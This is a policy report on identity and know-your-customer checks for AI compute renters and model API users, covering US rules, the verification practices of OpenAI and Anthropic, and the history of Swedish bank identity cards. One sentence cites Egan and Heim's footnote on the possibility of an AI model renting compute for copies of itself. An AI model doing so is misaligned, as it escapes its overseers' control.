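# Identity checks for customers of frontier AI: what national identity documents show about forgery, issuance and central databases

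## What an identity check on an AI customer has to establish

Companies that sell access to powerful artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly ask customers to prove who they are. An individual usually submits a selfie and a photograph of a passport, driving licence or national identity card. If the faces match and the document appears genuine, the company grants access to a service that anonymous users can't use. These checks matter most for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, because a model that can help a network's owner find security flaws can also help an intruder find them.

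Forgers have copied identity documents for about as long as governments have issued them. An AI company that accepts a passport relies on the passport office's work, so any mistake the office made carries over to the company's check. Whether a passport is good enough depends on what the company needs to know about the customer, which varies with what it sells.

### Renting the chips and using the model

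Training a large AI model takes a great deal of computing power, or "compute". Some developers buy their own chips, but many rent from compute providers such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which supply the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require these providers to identify their largest customers. They argued that nobody can recall a chip after export, whereas a provider can cut off a customer at any moment and already knows from billing how many chip-hours the customer has used. They suggested starting the checks at roughly the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. In 2023, that threshold would have covered only a handful of projects.

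A check can also come later, when the model is finished and people want to use it. They do so through an account with the company that runs the model, either directly or through an API, which lets their own software use the model. There are far more customers at this stage, and most want nothing dangerous. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety, gives the example of a genuine cybersecurity firm that uses AI to look for weaknesses at a bank so that it can fix them. An AI company might reasonably help that firm and refuse the same help to an unknown entity in North Korea.

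Neither check can replace the other. A group can train its own model on rented chips without being anyone's API customer, and a person can misuse a finished model without renting a data centre. Egan and Heim also conceded that some specialised models that needed little compute already raised concerns about biochemical weapons. Neither check covers people who download a model and run it on their own machines. This is one reason *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes offering the most capable systems only as a hosted service, with identification, logging and the power to revoke access.

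### A procedure from banking

Identity checks on AI customers are modeled on the know-your-customer (KYC) check, a business procedure, first required of banks, for establishing who a customer is and what risk they pose. *Banking's Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rules* (Murphy, 2001), a US Congressional Research Service report, traces the check's American history. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records and report large cash transactions. Enforcement and compliance were minimal for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. Egan and Heim recount that some customers responded by splitting their cash into deposits below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice known as structuring.

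In December 1988, the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from several countries, issued *Prevention of criminal use of the banking system*, which called on banks to identify properly everyone who did business with them. The statement had no legal force, but it made identification an international expectation. Many American banks informally followed a similar practice. When regulators proposed making it formal in December 1998, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation alone received 254,394 comments, most of them strongly opposed. Small banks complained about cost and individuals about privacy, and the regulators withdrew the proposal the following March.

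The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, first gave US banks a general duty to verify their customers' identities. The US Treasury's *Customer Identification Programs for Banks, Savings Associations, Credit Unions* (2003), which implements that duty, requires a bank to verify the identity of anyone who opens an account, record how it did so, and compare the name with government lists of suspected terrorists. The bank need only form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of the customer" and does not have to confirm every detail the customer supplies.

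Identity checks are expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. They expected a scheme for checking compute customers to cost far less because it would cover only large providers and few customers. That reasoning does not apply to API accounts, whose holders include students and one-person firms.

### What the providers hope to gain

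Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *Identity verification on Claude* that it checks identity to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and meet its legal obligations. In practice, a provider wants to deter misuse, enforce bans and export rules, and find out afterwards who was responsible for any misuse. These aims require different amounts of information about the customer.

Of the purposes an identity check can serve, deterrence requires the least documentation and depends most on how customers think. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began verifying organisations that use its API in April 2025, and it blamed a small minority of developers who deliberately broke its policies, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025). Customers who have just shown their own passports may hesitate to misuse the service, but those who have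 shown someone else's don't have the same reason to hesitate.

To enforce a ban, a provider has to recognise a customer who comes back under a new email address. It can do this without knowing the person's name if it has a reliable way to tell that this is the same person as before. Export rules are more demanding because they depend on which country or company is behind the customer, and an employee's passport shows little about either.

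Tracing abuse requires more from an identity check than any other purpose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for an international means of pausing AI development, would have cloud providers log all use under the customer's verified identity, so that access becomes "traceable, auditable, and revocable". But if a customer signed up with a stolen passport, the log would lead investigators to the passport's owner. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that anyone who thinks controlling entry to an API is enough is "getting a false sense of security".

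### Five claims behind one green tick

When a provider marks a customer as verified, it is relying on five separate claims:

1. The issuer identified the right person. (The issuer is the body that decides a person's identity is proven and hands out a document saying so.)
2. The document is genuine.
3. The person presenting it is its holder.
4. The holder is the customer, or may act for the customer.
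5. The customer is the one using the service.

An identity check on an AI customer has to establish several facts, and one can be false even when others are true. Suppose a nine-person start-up wants to use a model that its provider reserves for verified organisations, and an employee called Maria is to verify the firm's account with her identity card and phone. The authority that issued Maria's card may have identified her correctly, but the card shown to the camera could be a forgery with her name and another woman's photograph. The card could be genuine, but held up by Maria's sister, who looks like her. Maria could be using her own card, but have left the firm in the spring, and nobody there asked her to open an account in its name. Even if she still works there, the director asked her to verify the account and every test correctly passes, a colleague could later send the account's API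 key (the secret string of characters that the customer's software sends with each request) to a friend abroad, who uses the model from then on.

The sister's trick is impostor use, in which someone other than its holder uses a genuine document. It calls for a different defence from forgery. The current US government standard, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), lists a fake driving licence and a stolen passport as separate threats. To detect the fake, it recommends examining the security features and comparing the printed details with a trustworthy source. A stolen passport would pass both checks because it is genuine, so the main defence is to compare the applicant's face with the face on the document.

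A mistake by the issuer is harder to catch than either. Issuers mostly rely on source documents, such as a birth certificate or an older identity card, when they issue a new identity document. Suppose a stranger gets hold of Maria's birth certificate and applies for a card in Maria's name, submitting a photograph of herself. If the issuer approves the application, the stranger receives a genuine card with Maria's name and the stranger's face. She passes the forgery test because the card is genuine, and she passes the selfie test, however good the camera, because the face is hers. The bank rule largely accepts this risk. The US Treasury explained in 2003 that a bank may generally rely on government identification without determining whether the issuer was right to issue it, unless the document shows obvious signs of fraud. Temoshok and colleagues, however, grade documents partly by how rigorous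 the issuer's procedure was.

However, their standard covers only natural persons, not organisations, so it offers no test of whether Maria may act for the start-up. AI companies have to add their own check for this. Anthropic asks for a firm's legal name, address and registration number alongside one person's photo identification. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may also request evidence that this person has authority to complete the process. Who ultimately owns the firm is a separate question, and Maria may not know the answer.

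Verifying a customer's identity does not establish that the customer is the one using the service. American bank regulators faced this problem in 2002, when a draft rule would have required banks to verify every signatory on an account. Banks objected that many signatories were employees of corporate customers and changed constantly. Credit card banks had a stronger objection: a person could use someone else's card by telephone or over the internet without being a signatory, so checking signatories would not show who was spending the money. The regulators dropped the requirement. Like a card number, an API key works for anyone who has it.

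A criminal can also open an account by deceiving someone into passing the identity check with their own genuine document. Temoshok and colleagues describe a person who hands over identity evidence to an attacker posing as a potential employer. If the attacker also talks the victim through the selfie, the check identifies the victim correctly, but the attacker controls the account.

If each of the five claims held in 99 out of 100 cases where the earlier ones held, all five would hold in about 95 out of 100 (0.99^5 ≈ 0.951). That figure is an average over honest customers, for whom failures are accidents. It is little help in estimating how often a check would stop people who set out to beat it, because they will look for the claim that is easiest to fake and fake only that one.

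### Two kinds of error

A check can pass someone who should fail (false acceptance) or fail someone who should pass (false rejection). When a test produces a score, as a comparison of two faces does, the provider can reduce one kind of error by allowing more of the other. Requiring a closer match stops more impostors but also rejects more honest people with old photographs.

The harm from rejecting honest applicants is easy to underestimate because they far outnumber impostors. If a million people apply, 100 of them impostors, and the check gets 1% of each group wrong, it lets through one impostor and turns away 9,999 honest people. Fewer than one in a hundred of those it rejects are impostors. With numbers like these, a failed check is poor evidence of fraud, and a blurred photograph is a more likely explanation.

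Honest applicants who fail a check are hard to help. Temoshok and colleagues advise against telling applicants exactly which detail failed to match, since a fraudster could use the answer to work out which pieces of stolen information are correct. This means that an honest person who made a typing error isn't told what went wrong either. The standard therefore provides other routes, including specially trained staff who can decide unusual cases and people who can vouch for the applicant.

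Error rates also need to be read with the five claims in mind. The error rate of a document-and-selfie test covers only whether the document is genuine and whether the face matches. It does not count the case of the colleague who gave away the API key, because the test was right on both points.

### Identity, intent and authorisation

If all five claims hold, the provider knows who its customer is but still does not know what the customer intends to do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes KYC as verifying the "identity and intent" of clients, which combines two different tasks. Identity documents record a name, a date of birth and perhaps a nationality, but nothing about the person's plans. Temoshok and colleagues expressly exclude decisions about a person's suitability for a service from their standard.

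Banks infer intent mostly from customers' conduct. The Basel Committee's *Customer due diligence for banks* (2001) states that KYC goes beyond opening accounts and keeping records. Banks in the United States have had to report suspicious transactions since 1996, and as Murphy explains, one ground for suspicion is that a transaction is not the sort that the particular customer would normally make. Identity therefore helps indirectly, because a bank has to know whose account it is looking at before it can call a transaction unusual for that customer.

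AI providers can do something similar, with complications. A compute provider can ask what a customer plans to train, but Egan and Heim warned that the answer is hard to verify, and some providers sell "confidential" computing designed so that they cannot see the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggested looking at the type of chips, how they are networked and the hours of use, which the provider already knows. A company that runs a model can see more because it can inspect the requests, but their wording may not reveal the customer's purpose. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the announcement of a programme that gives defenders early access to the company's strongest security tools, acknowledged that it can be difficult to tell defensive work from an attack. Its example was the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from the code's owner or from someone who stole it.

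Knowing who is asking helps a provider judge how likely misuse is, so a request from an established security firm should be treated differently from the same request by an account created yesterday. But a valid passport cannot rule out misuse, because everyone who misuses a model does so for a first time. The help page for OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* accordingly lists identity as one factor among several, alongside risk and intended use, and limits approved users to lawful and authorised security work. Authorisation here means permission from the owner of the system under test, which is separate from Maria's authority to sign up for her firm. A provider that wants to confirm this permission has to ask for a contract or a letter from the owner.

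## What compute providers and AI companies require of their customers

In late 2026, a company that wants to rent hundreds of advanced chips has to prove different things from a programmer who wants to use a finished model. US export law on chips in data centres abroad depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent company are headquartered. OpenAI and Anthropic set their own requirements for access to their models, and mostly ask for an individual's passport or driving licence.

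### Egan and Heim's scheme

The United States began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American cloud providers had no duty to find out who was renting. In July 2023 a bill in Congress proposed to ban such rentals. Egan and Heim thought a blanket ban would backfire because American providers would lose business and Chinese developers would build their own capacity or rent elsewhere. They wanted rentals to continue under supervision, with the option of cutting off particular customers.

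Under the proposed scheme, a provider would convert the chip-hours on a customer's bill into a total number of calculations. Once that total passed a set threshold, the provider would have to gather information about the customer, look for signs of fraud and keep records. If the customer matched a "high-risk" profile drawn up by the government, the provider would report it, and the government could order the provider to refuse service. Customers below the threshold would not be checked. The government would revisit the threshold regularly, since developers keep learning to train models with less compute.

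A fixed threshold gives people a reason to stay just under it, as bank customers did with their cash deposits. A developer could train a model halfway with one provider, then copy it to another and finish training it there, so each provider would see only half the total compute. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to cooperate with each other and with the government. They also asked for official guidance on antitrust law, which competitors can violate by sharing information.

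The scheme covered compute used to develop models, but not compute used to run them. In a footnote, Egan and Heim considered the possibility that an AI model might try to rent compute for copies of itself. They wanted safeguards to ensure that every customer renting compute is a legitimate legal entity.

### The draft rule of January 2024

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule requiring American companies that rent out servers, storage and other computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Allison and Triolo's *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (2024) traces the rule to January 2021, when President Trump ordered the department to impose such checks after hackers linked to Russia had broken into US government networks in the SolarWinds attack. The industry pushed back and the work stalled. President Biden's October 2023 executive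 order on AI revived it, with a new emphasis on who was training large models.

The draft would have required each provider to maintain a written Customer Identification Program, which the law firm Blank Rome compared to the KYC information that banks keep. Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and identify each account's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if someone else signs for it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had the same duties. The checks were aimed at foreign customers, but a provider can hardly tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them.

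Providers would also have had to report any transaction with a foreign customer that could lead to the training of a large AI model with uses in cyberattacks. This duty depended on the provider's "knowledge" of such a transaction. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the draft defined knowledge to include awareness that one was highly probable, which the authorities could infer from wilful blindness. Each report would have given the expected amount of compute, the start and finish dates, details of the model, and the customer's security practices, including any past breaches. The department could then have used "special measures" to make the provider close the account or refuse to open one.

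Allison and Triolo pointed out that cloud companies know what they have billed, but would probably have to rely on customers for information about security breaches and safety testing. The customers who most worry the government have the most reason to lie. Allison and Triolo also expected the rule to cause resentment abroad, because it would let the US government cut off another country's AI developers on its own authority.

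They nevertheless thought such complaints unlikely to derail the rule, and the department planned to finish it by the end of 2024. The rule seems never to have taken effect. President Trump revoked the 2023 order, one of the rule's two legal bases, in January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies, still lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

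The US government instead reintroduced customer checks through export law. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 set conditions for licences to export certain chips to China, including that the recipient must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. This makes the Chinese buyer responsible for checking its own users, which is odd if the concern is that the buyer may disagree with Washington about who is dangerous.

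### The rule on remote access to chips

Until November 2026, a data centre outside China could legally rent a Chinese company the use of chips that nobody could ship to China without a licence. This was legal because of an official opinion of January 2009, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing cloud computing fell outside the export regulations. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, recounts this history and concludes that the new rule narrows the old position considerably without abolishing it.

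The rule itself is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, and the rule took effect on 19 November. According to the press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that a recent executive order substitutes for "artificial intelligence".)

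The rule regulates the rental of computing power through controls on the chips. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China, including Hong Kong, is the embargoed country that matters most here. The bureau decides applications case by case.

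A distributor that sells chips to a data centre in Finland needs a licence if it knows the centre will rent most of them to a company based in Shenzhen. If the Finnish operator signs up the Shenzhen company two years after a legal sale, the operator needs the licence. These requirements still apply if the chips are built into a foreign-made server, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

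#### How much compute is "significant"

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI training in 2023, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, or fewer of the faster chips released since.

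Operators can't get under the threshold simply by spreading the chips over several buildings, because the count covers all "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities with network connections that let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the machines that serve Chinese-headquartered customers separate from the rest. It also suggests that the industry consider commenting on the threshold and the counting method to the bureau, which accepts comments until 19 January 2027.

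TPP measures speed, whereas Egan and Heim wanted to count total calculations, so a customer can stay below a TPP threshold and still reach a large total by renting chips for longer. Running at 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s perform about 9 × 10^24 operations in a year. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at around 2 × 10^25 operations. If a data centre and its linked sites had no other customers of this kind, a Chinese company could rent those 750 chips, stay below the 2026 threshold, and still pass a total-compute threshold set at GPT-4's level in a little over two years. The bureau can probably tolerate this, since the leading developers now use far more compute than GPT-4 took. However, the 2026 threshold also applies to customers who only run models, a group that Egan and Heim had left out.

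#### Headquarters, parents and owners

A passport is almost useless for this test, because the test covers a Swede who rents chips for the Stockholm subsidiary of a Beijing group but not a Chinese citizen who runs an independent company from Singapore. The provider has to establish where a company is really run from, then trace its ownership up to the ultimate parent.

According to its summary, the rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to "perform robust due diligence on their customers". These checks have to cover any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or the embargoed countries, which is wider than the licence test. If a Chinese fund owns 30% of the Singapore company, the headquarters test alone still doesn't require a licence, but the data centre is supposed to have found the fund. Minority stakes may matter mainly as a clue that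 the declared parent isn't the real one. It is hard for an operator to discover a deliberately hidden parent company, a problem covered in "Finding the company behind a compute rental".

The duty to examine customers also follows from how US export law defines "knowledge". The definition, like the one in the abandoned 2024 draft, includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and deliberately avoiding the facts counts as evidence of knowledge. An operator that never asks who owns its largest customer is therefore taking a legal risk.

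Data centres that provided this much compute to such companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster consider some of the rule's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements open to dispute. The operators can point out that the government had told the industry since 2009 that the regulations didn't cover cloud capacity.

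Commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, are exempt. An operator relying on this exemption presumably has to know what its customer is running, and it can't learn that from a company name.

The headquarters test can also help a company. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because the bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will divert the chips. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

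#### Chips that stay in the United States

The rule's summary refers to exports to "overseas data centers", so the new licence requirement appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia from a provider that bought them in the United States. The 2024 draft would have covered that company because it applied to American providers' foreign customers in general.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which according to Allison and Triolo had about two-thirds of the world market for rented infrastructure in 2024, already collected names, addresses and other basic details to open accounts. They could also see when a customer was using a great deal of computing power. Microsoft had called for KYC checks on users of AI compute before Egan and Heim published their scheme. But the details needed to open an ordinary account don't show that the customer's name is real, and they provide little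 information about who owns a company.

### Identity checks by OpenAI and Anthropic

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks every customer for identification. OpenAI may ask before a customer can use certain products, features, models or programmes, and it verifies the person, the business or both, depending on the case. Advertisers need only the business check. Anthropic is introducing verification for "a few use cases". It may ask when a customer tries to use particular capabilities, or as part of a routine integrity check or another safety measure. An existing customer may therefore have to produce a passport without having asked for anything new.

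#### The document

Anthropic and OpenAI both require an original, physical, government-issued identity document that is legible, undamaged and in date, and that carries a photograph. OpenAI also requires the holder's full name and date of birth. Both accept passports, driving licences, state or provincial identity cards and national identity cards. OpenAI also accepts residence permits and employment authorisation cards, which helps people who live outside their own country. Anthropic accepts documents from "most countries", and OpenAI accepts them from a list of supported countries.

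The companies are just as similar in what they reject. They don't accept student cards, bank cards or company badges, because no government issued them. They also reject temporary paper documents, photocopies, scans and screenshots. OpenAI explicitly rules out vehicle registration documents and licence plates as well.

Both also refuse digital identity documents, including the mobile driving licences that some US states issue, so customers who have one still need a physical document. This makes sense for a check that relies on photographs, because a phone can display any picture and a camera pointed at the screen has no paper, print or plastic to examine. A mobile driving licence carries a cryptographic signature from its issuer, which would be much harder to forge than a plastic card, but software has to read the licence's data to check the signature.

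The term "government-issued" can also be ambiguous. In most countries it covers every serious identity document, but in Sweden banks have long issued identity cards too, and those don't clearly qualify.

#### The selfie

Both companies write that they *may* also ask customers for a selfie, in Anthropic's case a live one taken with a phone, so some customers presumably pass with the document alone. The selfie is the check's only guard against impostor use, because it requires the impostor to resemble the photograph or fool the camera. The section "Checking a document and a face through a camera" covers how often impostors succeed.

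Anthropic leaves the procedure to a contractor, Persona Identities, which collects and holds the images.

#### The business

Anthropic asks an organisation only for its basic details and one person's identity document, possibly with a selfie. OpenAI can ask for much more, including a tax or registration number, current business documents, and an account of what the organisation does or how it plans to use OpenAI's services. The organisation's name must match official records exactly. Reviewers may compare this information with business or tax registers and screen the organisation for legal and other risks.

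A match with the register shows that a firm of that name exists. Business registers in many countries are open to the public, so an outsider can copy a real firm's number and address in a few minutes. OpenAI's further request for proof that the applicant is authorised to act for the firm is therefore the important one, but OpenAI makes it only in some cases. Neither company's published list includes the firm's owners or ultimate parent, on which the chip rule depends, though OpenAI's risk screening may cover them.

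#### One person, one account

OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and may block access after further attempts. Anthropic's help page sets no such limit.

The limit helps enforce bans more than the document check does by itself. Without it, a banned customer could open a new account under another email address and show the same passport again. The limit means that every new account requires another person who agrees to show their face or is tricked into it. OpenAI still has to notice when one person uses a passport the first time and a driving licence the second. Comparing the name and date of birth on both would help, although two people with a common name can share both.

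The limit also burdens honest customers. If Maria, who verified the nine-person start-up's account, moves to another firm that needs its own account, the limit, taken literally, prevents her from verifying it. Her new employer will have to find a colleague who has never verified an account for anyone else. Freelancers who set up systems for several clients have the same problem every few months.

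#### After a refusal

A customer who fails OpenAI's check keeps whatever access they already had. Staff can't override the result, and the customer can't get further details about the decision. The company allows retries and appeals only for some checks, and the customer has to check the notice to see whether theirs is one of them.

Anthropic is more lenient. It gives the customer several attempts and accepts a different document. The company says that better lighting, another photograph or another document fixes most failures. Someone who has used up the attempts can fill in a form asking Anthropic's staff to look at the case, which is closer to the human review that Temoshok and colleagues recommend. Honest people probably make up most of those who fail, so OpenAI seems to gain little from ruling out a human decision beyond lower costs and protection against applicants who are good at persuading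 staff.

Passing an identity check doesn't guarantee access. OpenAI's approval for one product may not carry over to another, and some features require a separate review. Anthropic can ban a verified customer for breaking its usage policy, and a banned customer appeals to a different team.

### Vetted access for security work

Security researchers need models to do things that AI companies normally block, such as looking for ways into a network, and they must provide more than proof of identity to get this access. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic announced a new version of its Cyber Verification Program that merged two existing programmes (Reuters, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams*, Claims Journal, 2026). Project Glasswing had given organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models for cybersecurity. The earlier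 Cyber Verification Program had given vetted teams weaker safeguards on other Claude models.

The new programme has three tiers. Members of all three can use the same models, including Mythos 5.1, and the tiers differ in what members may do with them:

- **Defense** covers work such as responding to incidents and analysing malicious software. Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, maintainers of open-source software and researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities can apply.
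- **Red Team** adds authorised attacks on systems to test their defences. Only organisations can apply.
- **Specialized** has the fewest restrictions. Anthropic reserves it for a small group of organisations with authorisation to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks, and it vets each member together with the US government. Glasswing's existing members move into this tier.

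Each tier has its own verification requirements and security controls. As the permitted work gets more dangerous, the organisation's role matters more and the applicant's identity document less. A passport can't show that somebody tests power grids for a living, but a government that oversees the grid may well know who does.

A researcher's record of reported vulnerabilities is evidence of past conduct that other people can confirm. Building one used to take years of skilled work, but it may be getting easier. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026 with the help of Anthropic's models. Someone who wanted to look like an established researcher could now use a weaker, freely available model to find and report a few minor flaws, so reports from before 2026 are probably better evidence than recent ones.

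OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, which likewise weighs risk and intended use alongside identity.

### The requirements compared

The last column of the table assumes that the evidence is genuine and that the provider has examined it properly.

| Provider and check | Trigger | Evidence required | What the evidence proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres abroad and chip exporters, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2026 rule | Over 12 million TPP for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country | "Robust due diligence" on the customer, including direct and indirect ownership; a licence above the threshold | Where the customer and its parent have their headquarters, but not which people use the chips |
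| Amazon, Microsoft and Google, ordinary cloud accounts in 2024, according to Allison and Triolo | Opening an account | Name, address and other basic details | That someone supplied these details |
| OpenAI, identity check | Certain products, features, models or programmes | Physical government-issued document; selfie on request; one account or organisation per person | That the document is genuine and, with a selfie, that its holder took part |
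| OpenAI, business check | Certain products, features, models or programmes, including advertising | Legal name, address and business documents; registration number and proof of authority on request | That the firm exists and, with proof of authority, that the applicant may act for it |
| Anthropic, individuals | Certain capabilities, routine integrity checks, other safety and compliance measures | Physical government-issued document; live selfie on request | That the document is genuine and, with a selfie, that its holder took part |
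| Anthropic, organisations | As for individuals | Legal name, address and registration number; one person's document; live selfie on request | That the firm exists and who applied, but not that this person may act for it |
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program, according to Claims Journal | Security work that the normal safeguards restrict | Varies by tier: for independent researchers, a record of reported vulnerabilities; for the Specialized tier, authorisation to test safety-critical systems and joint vetting with the US government | Past conduct or a professional role, but not what the member will do next |
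| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Security work with the company's strongest tools | Identity, along with an assessment of risk and intended use | Who the applicant is and what they say they intend to do |

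## Sweden's bank-issued identity cards

OpenAI and Anthropic accept only government-issued identity documents. In Sweden, however, banks issued people's everyday identity cards for much of the late twentieth century, and they issue the electronic identification that nearly every Swedish adult uses today. The banks took on this job in the 1960s, without a legal mandate, because they had begun handling the wages of people they didn't know and needed to find out who was cashing the cheques.

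### Watches, season tickets and the phonebook

In the late 1950s, Swedish commercial banks began persuading employers to pay wages into cheque accounts instead of handing out cash. A local branch typically enrolled a company's whole workforce at once. Banks opened more than a million of these accounts between 1957 and 1966, in a country of 7.6 million people, and only about 5% of the new customers had held a current account before. Branch staff had known their earlier cheque customers personally, but they did not know the workers enrolled from an employer such as a car factory.

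At first the banks saw no problem. One manager wrote in 1956 that employers would step in if workers misused their accounts, and that knowing this would keep most people careful. Banks did contact employers about overdrawn accounts, and the bank inspectorate had to remind the banks that bank secrecy protected workers too.

Clerks who asked for proof of identity took whatever the customer had, including firearms licences, tax cards, visiting cards, railway season tickets, and sometimes a uniform, a wedding ring or a gold watch with an inscription. Some asked for the customer's home address and checked it in the phonebook, where a thief could have found it beforehand. The driving licence was better than most of these because it had a photograph, but it was easy to forge and never expired.

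Many clerks preferred not to ask for identification, because customers took the request as an accusation. In 1957 an accountant told a bank official that the request amounted to suspecting him of being "a skilled criminal". Banks taught their staff to reply that the identity check protected the customer's money.

### A card the state declined to issue

A working group of the Bankers' Association designed the first bank identity card in 1962. It had a photograph, a signature and an expiry date, on paper intended to resist forgery, under a plastic cover. The holder's national registration number was optional. Banks were to issue the card only to people they knew or whose identity they could establish with certainty, so much depended on the clerk's judgment.

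The bankers weren't sure that issuing identity cards was their business. One bank's lawyer explained in a staff magazine that the passport was too easy to forge and too valuable to carry every day, but added that it would probably make more sense for a government agency to supply the cards. A government committee had proposed a citizen's card in 1944, together with the registration number, but the state introduced only the number, in 1947.

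A 1963 parliamentary bill proposed that the authorities provide identity documents. The Bankers' Association agreed that they should take an active part. Parliament voted the bill down, pointing out that the banks had already started to distribute cards, so a stopgap became the reason for not making a permanent arrangement. Governments that leave the identification of API customers to AI companies could easily reason the same way.

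### Who set the standard

Cheque fraud kept growing, and in 1965 the banks, in consultation with the National Police Board, made identity checks compulsory and shortened the list of acceptable documents. The retailers' federation wanted a uniform card and thought the banks should supply it to every account holder, because "it was the banks that gave rise to this evil".

In 1968 the banks and the state set up a company, AB ID-kort, to make the cards. Commercial and savings banks owned half of it, and the state owned the rest through the Post Office, a manufacturer of photographic paper and the nuclear company AB Atomenergi, whose isotope technology let machines check whether a card was valid. The radioactivity worried some people. AB ID-kort made identity cards for banks and post offices to issue, staff cards for employers and, from 1973, a new driving licence. Banks, shops and public authorities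 would now accept only these documents and the passport as proof of identity.

The company had no legal monopoly, but a rival needed the banks' approval. The Bankers' Association ran a Board for Identity Documents. The bank inspectorate and industry also sat on it, but the banks had most of the influence. The board refused to approve a Polaroid card that met the 1972 security requirements and that Volvo already used for its staff. In 1974 the board approved a card from another manufacturer, AB Rollfilm, but the banks declined to distribute it. Rollfilm complained to the ombudsman for freedom of trade that the card was practically impossible to market without the banks.

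The banks may have had good reasons, since a shop assistant can learn to recognise one card more easily than five. But they also owned half of the company whose cards the newcomers wanted to replace. AI companies that hand document checks to a contractor create a similar gatekeeper on a smaller scale, because customers can't use even a good document if the contractor's software can't read it.

Another government inquiry in the early 1970s considered creating a national authority to supervise identity control. The idea had strong support, including from the Bankers' Association, but the inquiry didn't propose it. State supervision remained indirect, through the inspectorate's yearly review of the banks.

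From 1981 the cards followed a certified Swedish standard, and Swedes came to call them SIS-marked cards, after the Swedish Standards Institute. 2017 års ID-kortsutredning's *Ett säkert statligt ID-kort* (2019), the report of a government inquiry into identity documents, describes who controlled the cards by then. No law regulated them. The institute, an independent non-profit association, published the standard, and interested parties in the industry decided its contents. The state could comment like any other participant, but its view did not necessarily count for more. A private company, DNV, licensed the manufacturers and approved the issuers. The industry also decided which cards bank clerks should accept. The Bankers' Association, now called Finance Sweden in English, describes its handbook on this as a summary of "self-regulation".

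### The cheque boycott

Until 1971, the banks reimbursed shops for forged cheques of up to 500 kronor. For amounts above 300 kronor, the guarantee applied only if the sales clerk had checked the customer's identity and noted the document on the back of the cheque. A 1970 study by the Bankers' Association found that almost half of the forged cheques above 300 kronor used in shops had no such note.

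On the police board's recommendation, the banks withdrew the guarantee from 1 July 1971, so that shops would bear the losses and check more carefully. Retailers announced that they would stop taking cheques from the same day.

The dispute took more than a year to settle. Under the agreement of late 1972, shops would accept cheques again, provided the banks supplied at least 90% of their cheque customers with one of the new identity cards or driving licences by 1 February 1973. Shops would inspect an identity document for every cheque, however small. AB ID-kort sped up production and had made more than five million cards by the end of 1974, in a country of 8.1 million people.

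The banks deserve some credit for issuing the cards quickly, but retailers forced them to. In 1963 the bankers had expected to hand out cards gradually, starting with new account holders. It is unclear how much fraud the cards prevented. Recorded cheque fraud dipped in the early 1970s, but there was less opportunity to use a forged cheque while shops were refusing all cheques.

The dispute shows more clearly that people check identity carelessly when somebody else bears the losses from their mistakes. AI companies are probably more like the shops before July 1971 than after it, because if an impostor uses a model to break into a hospital's network, most of the damage falls on the hospital.

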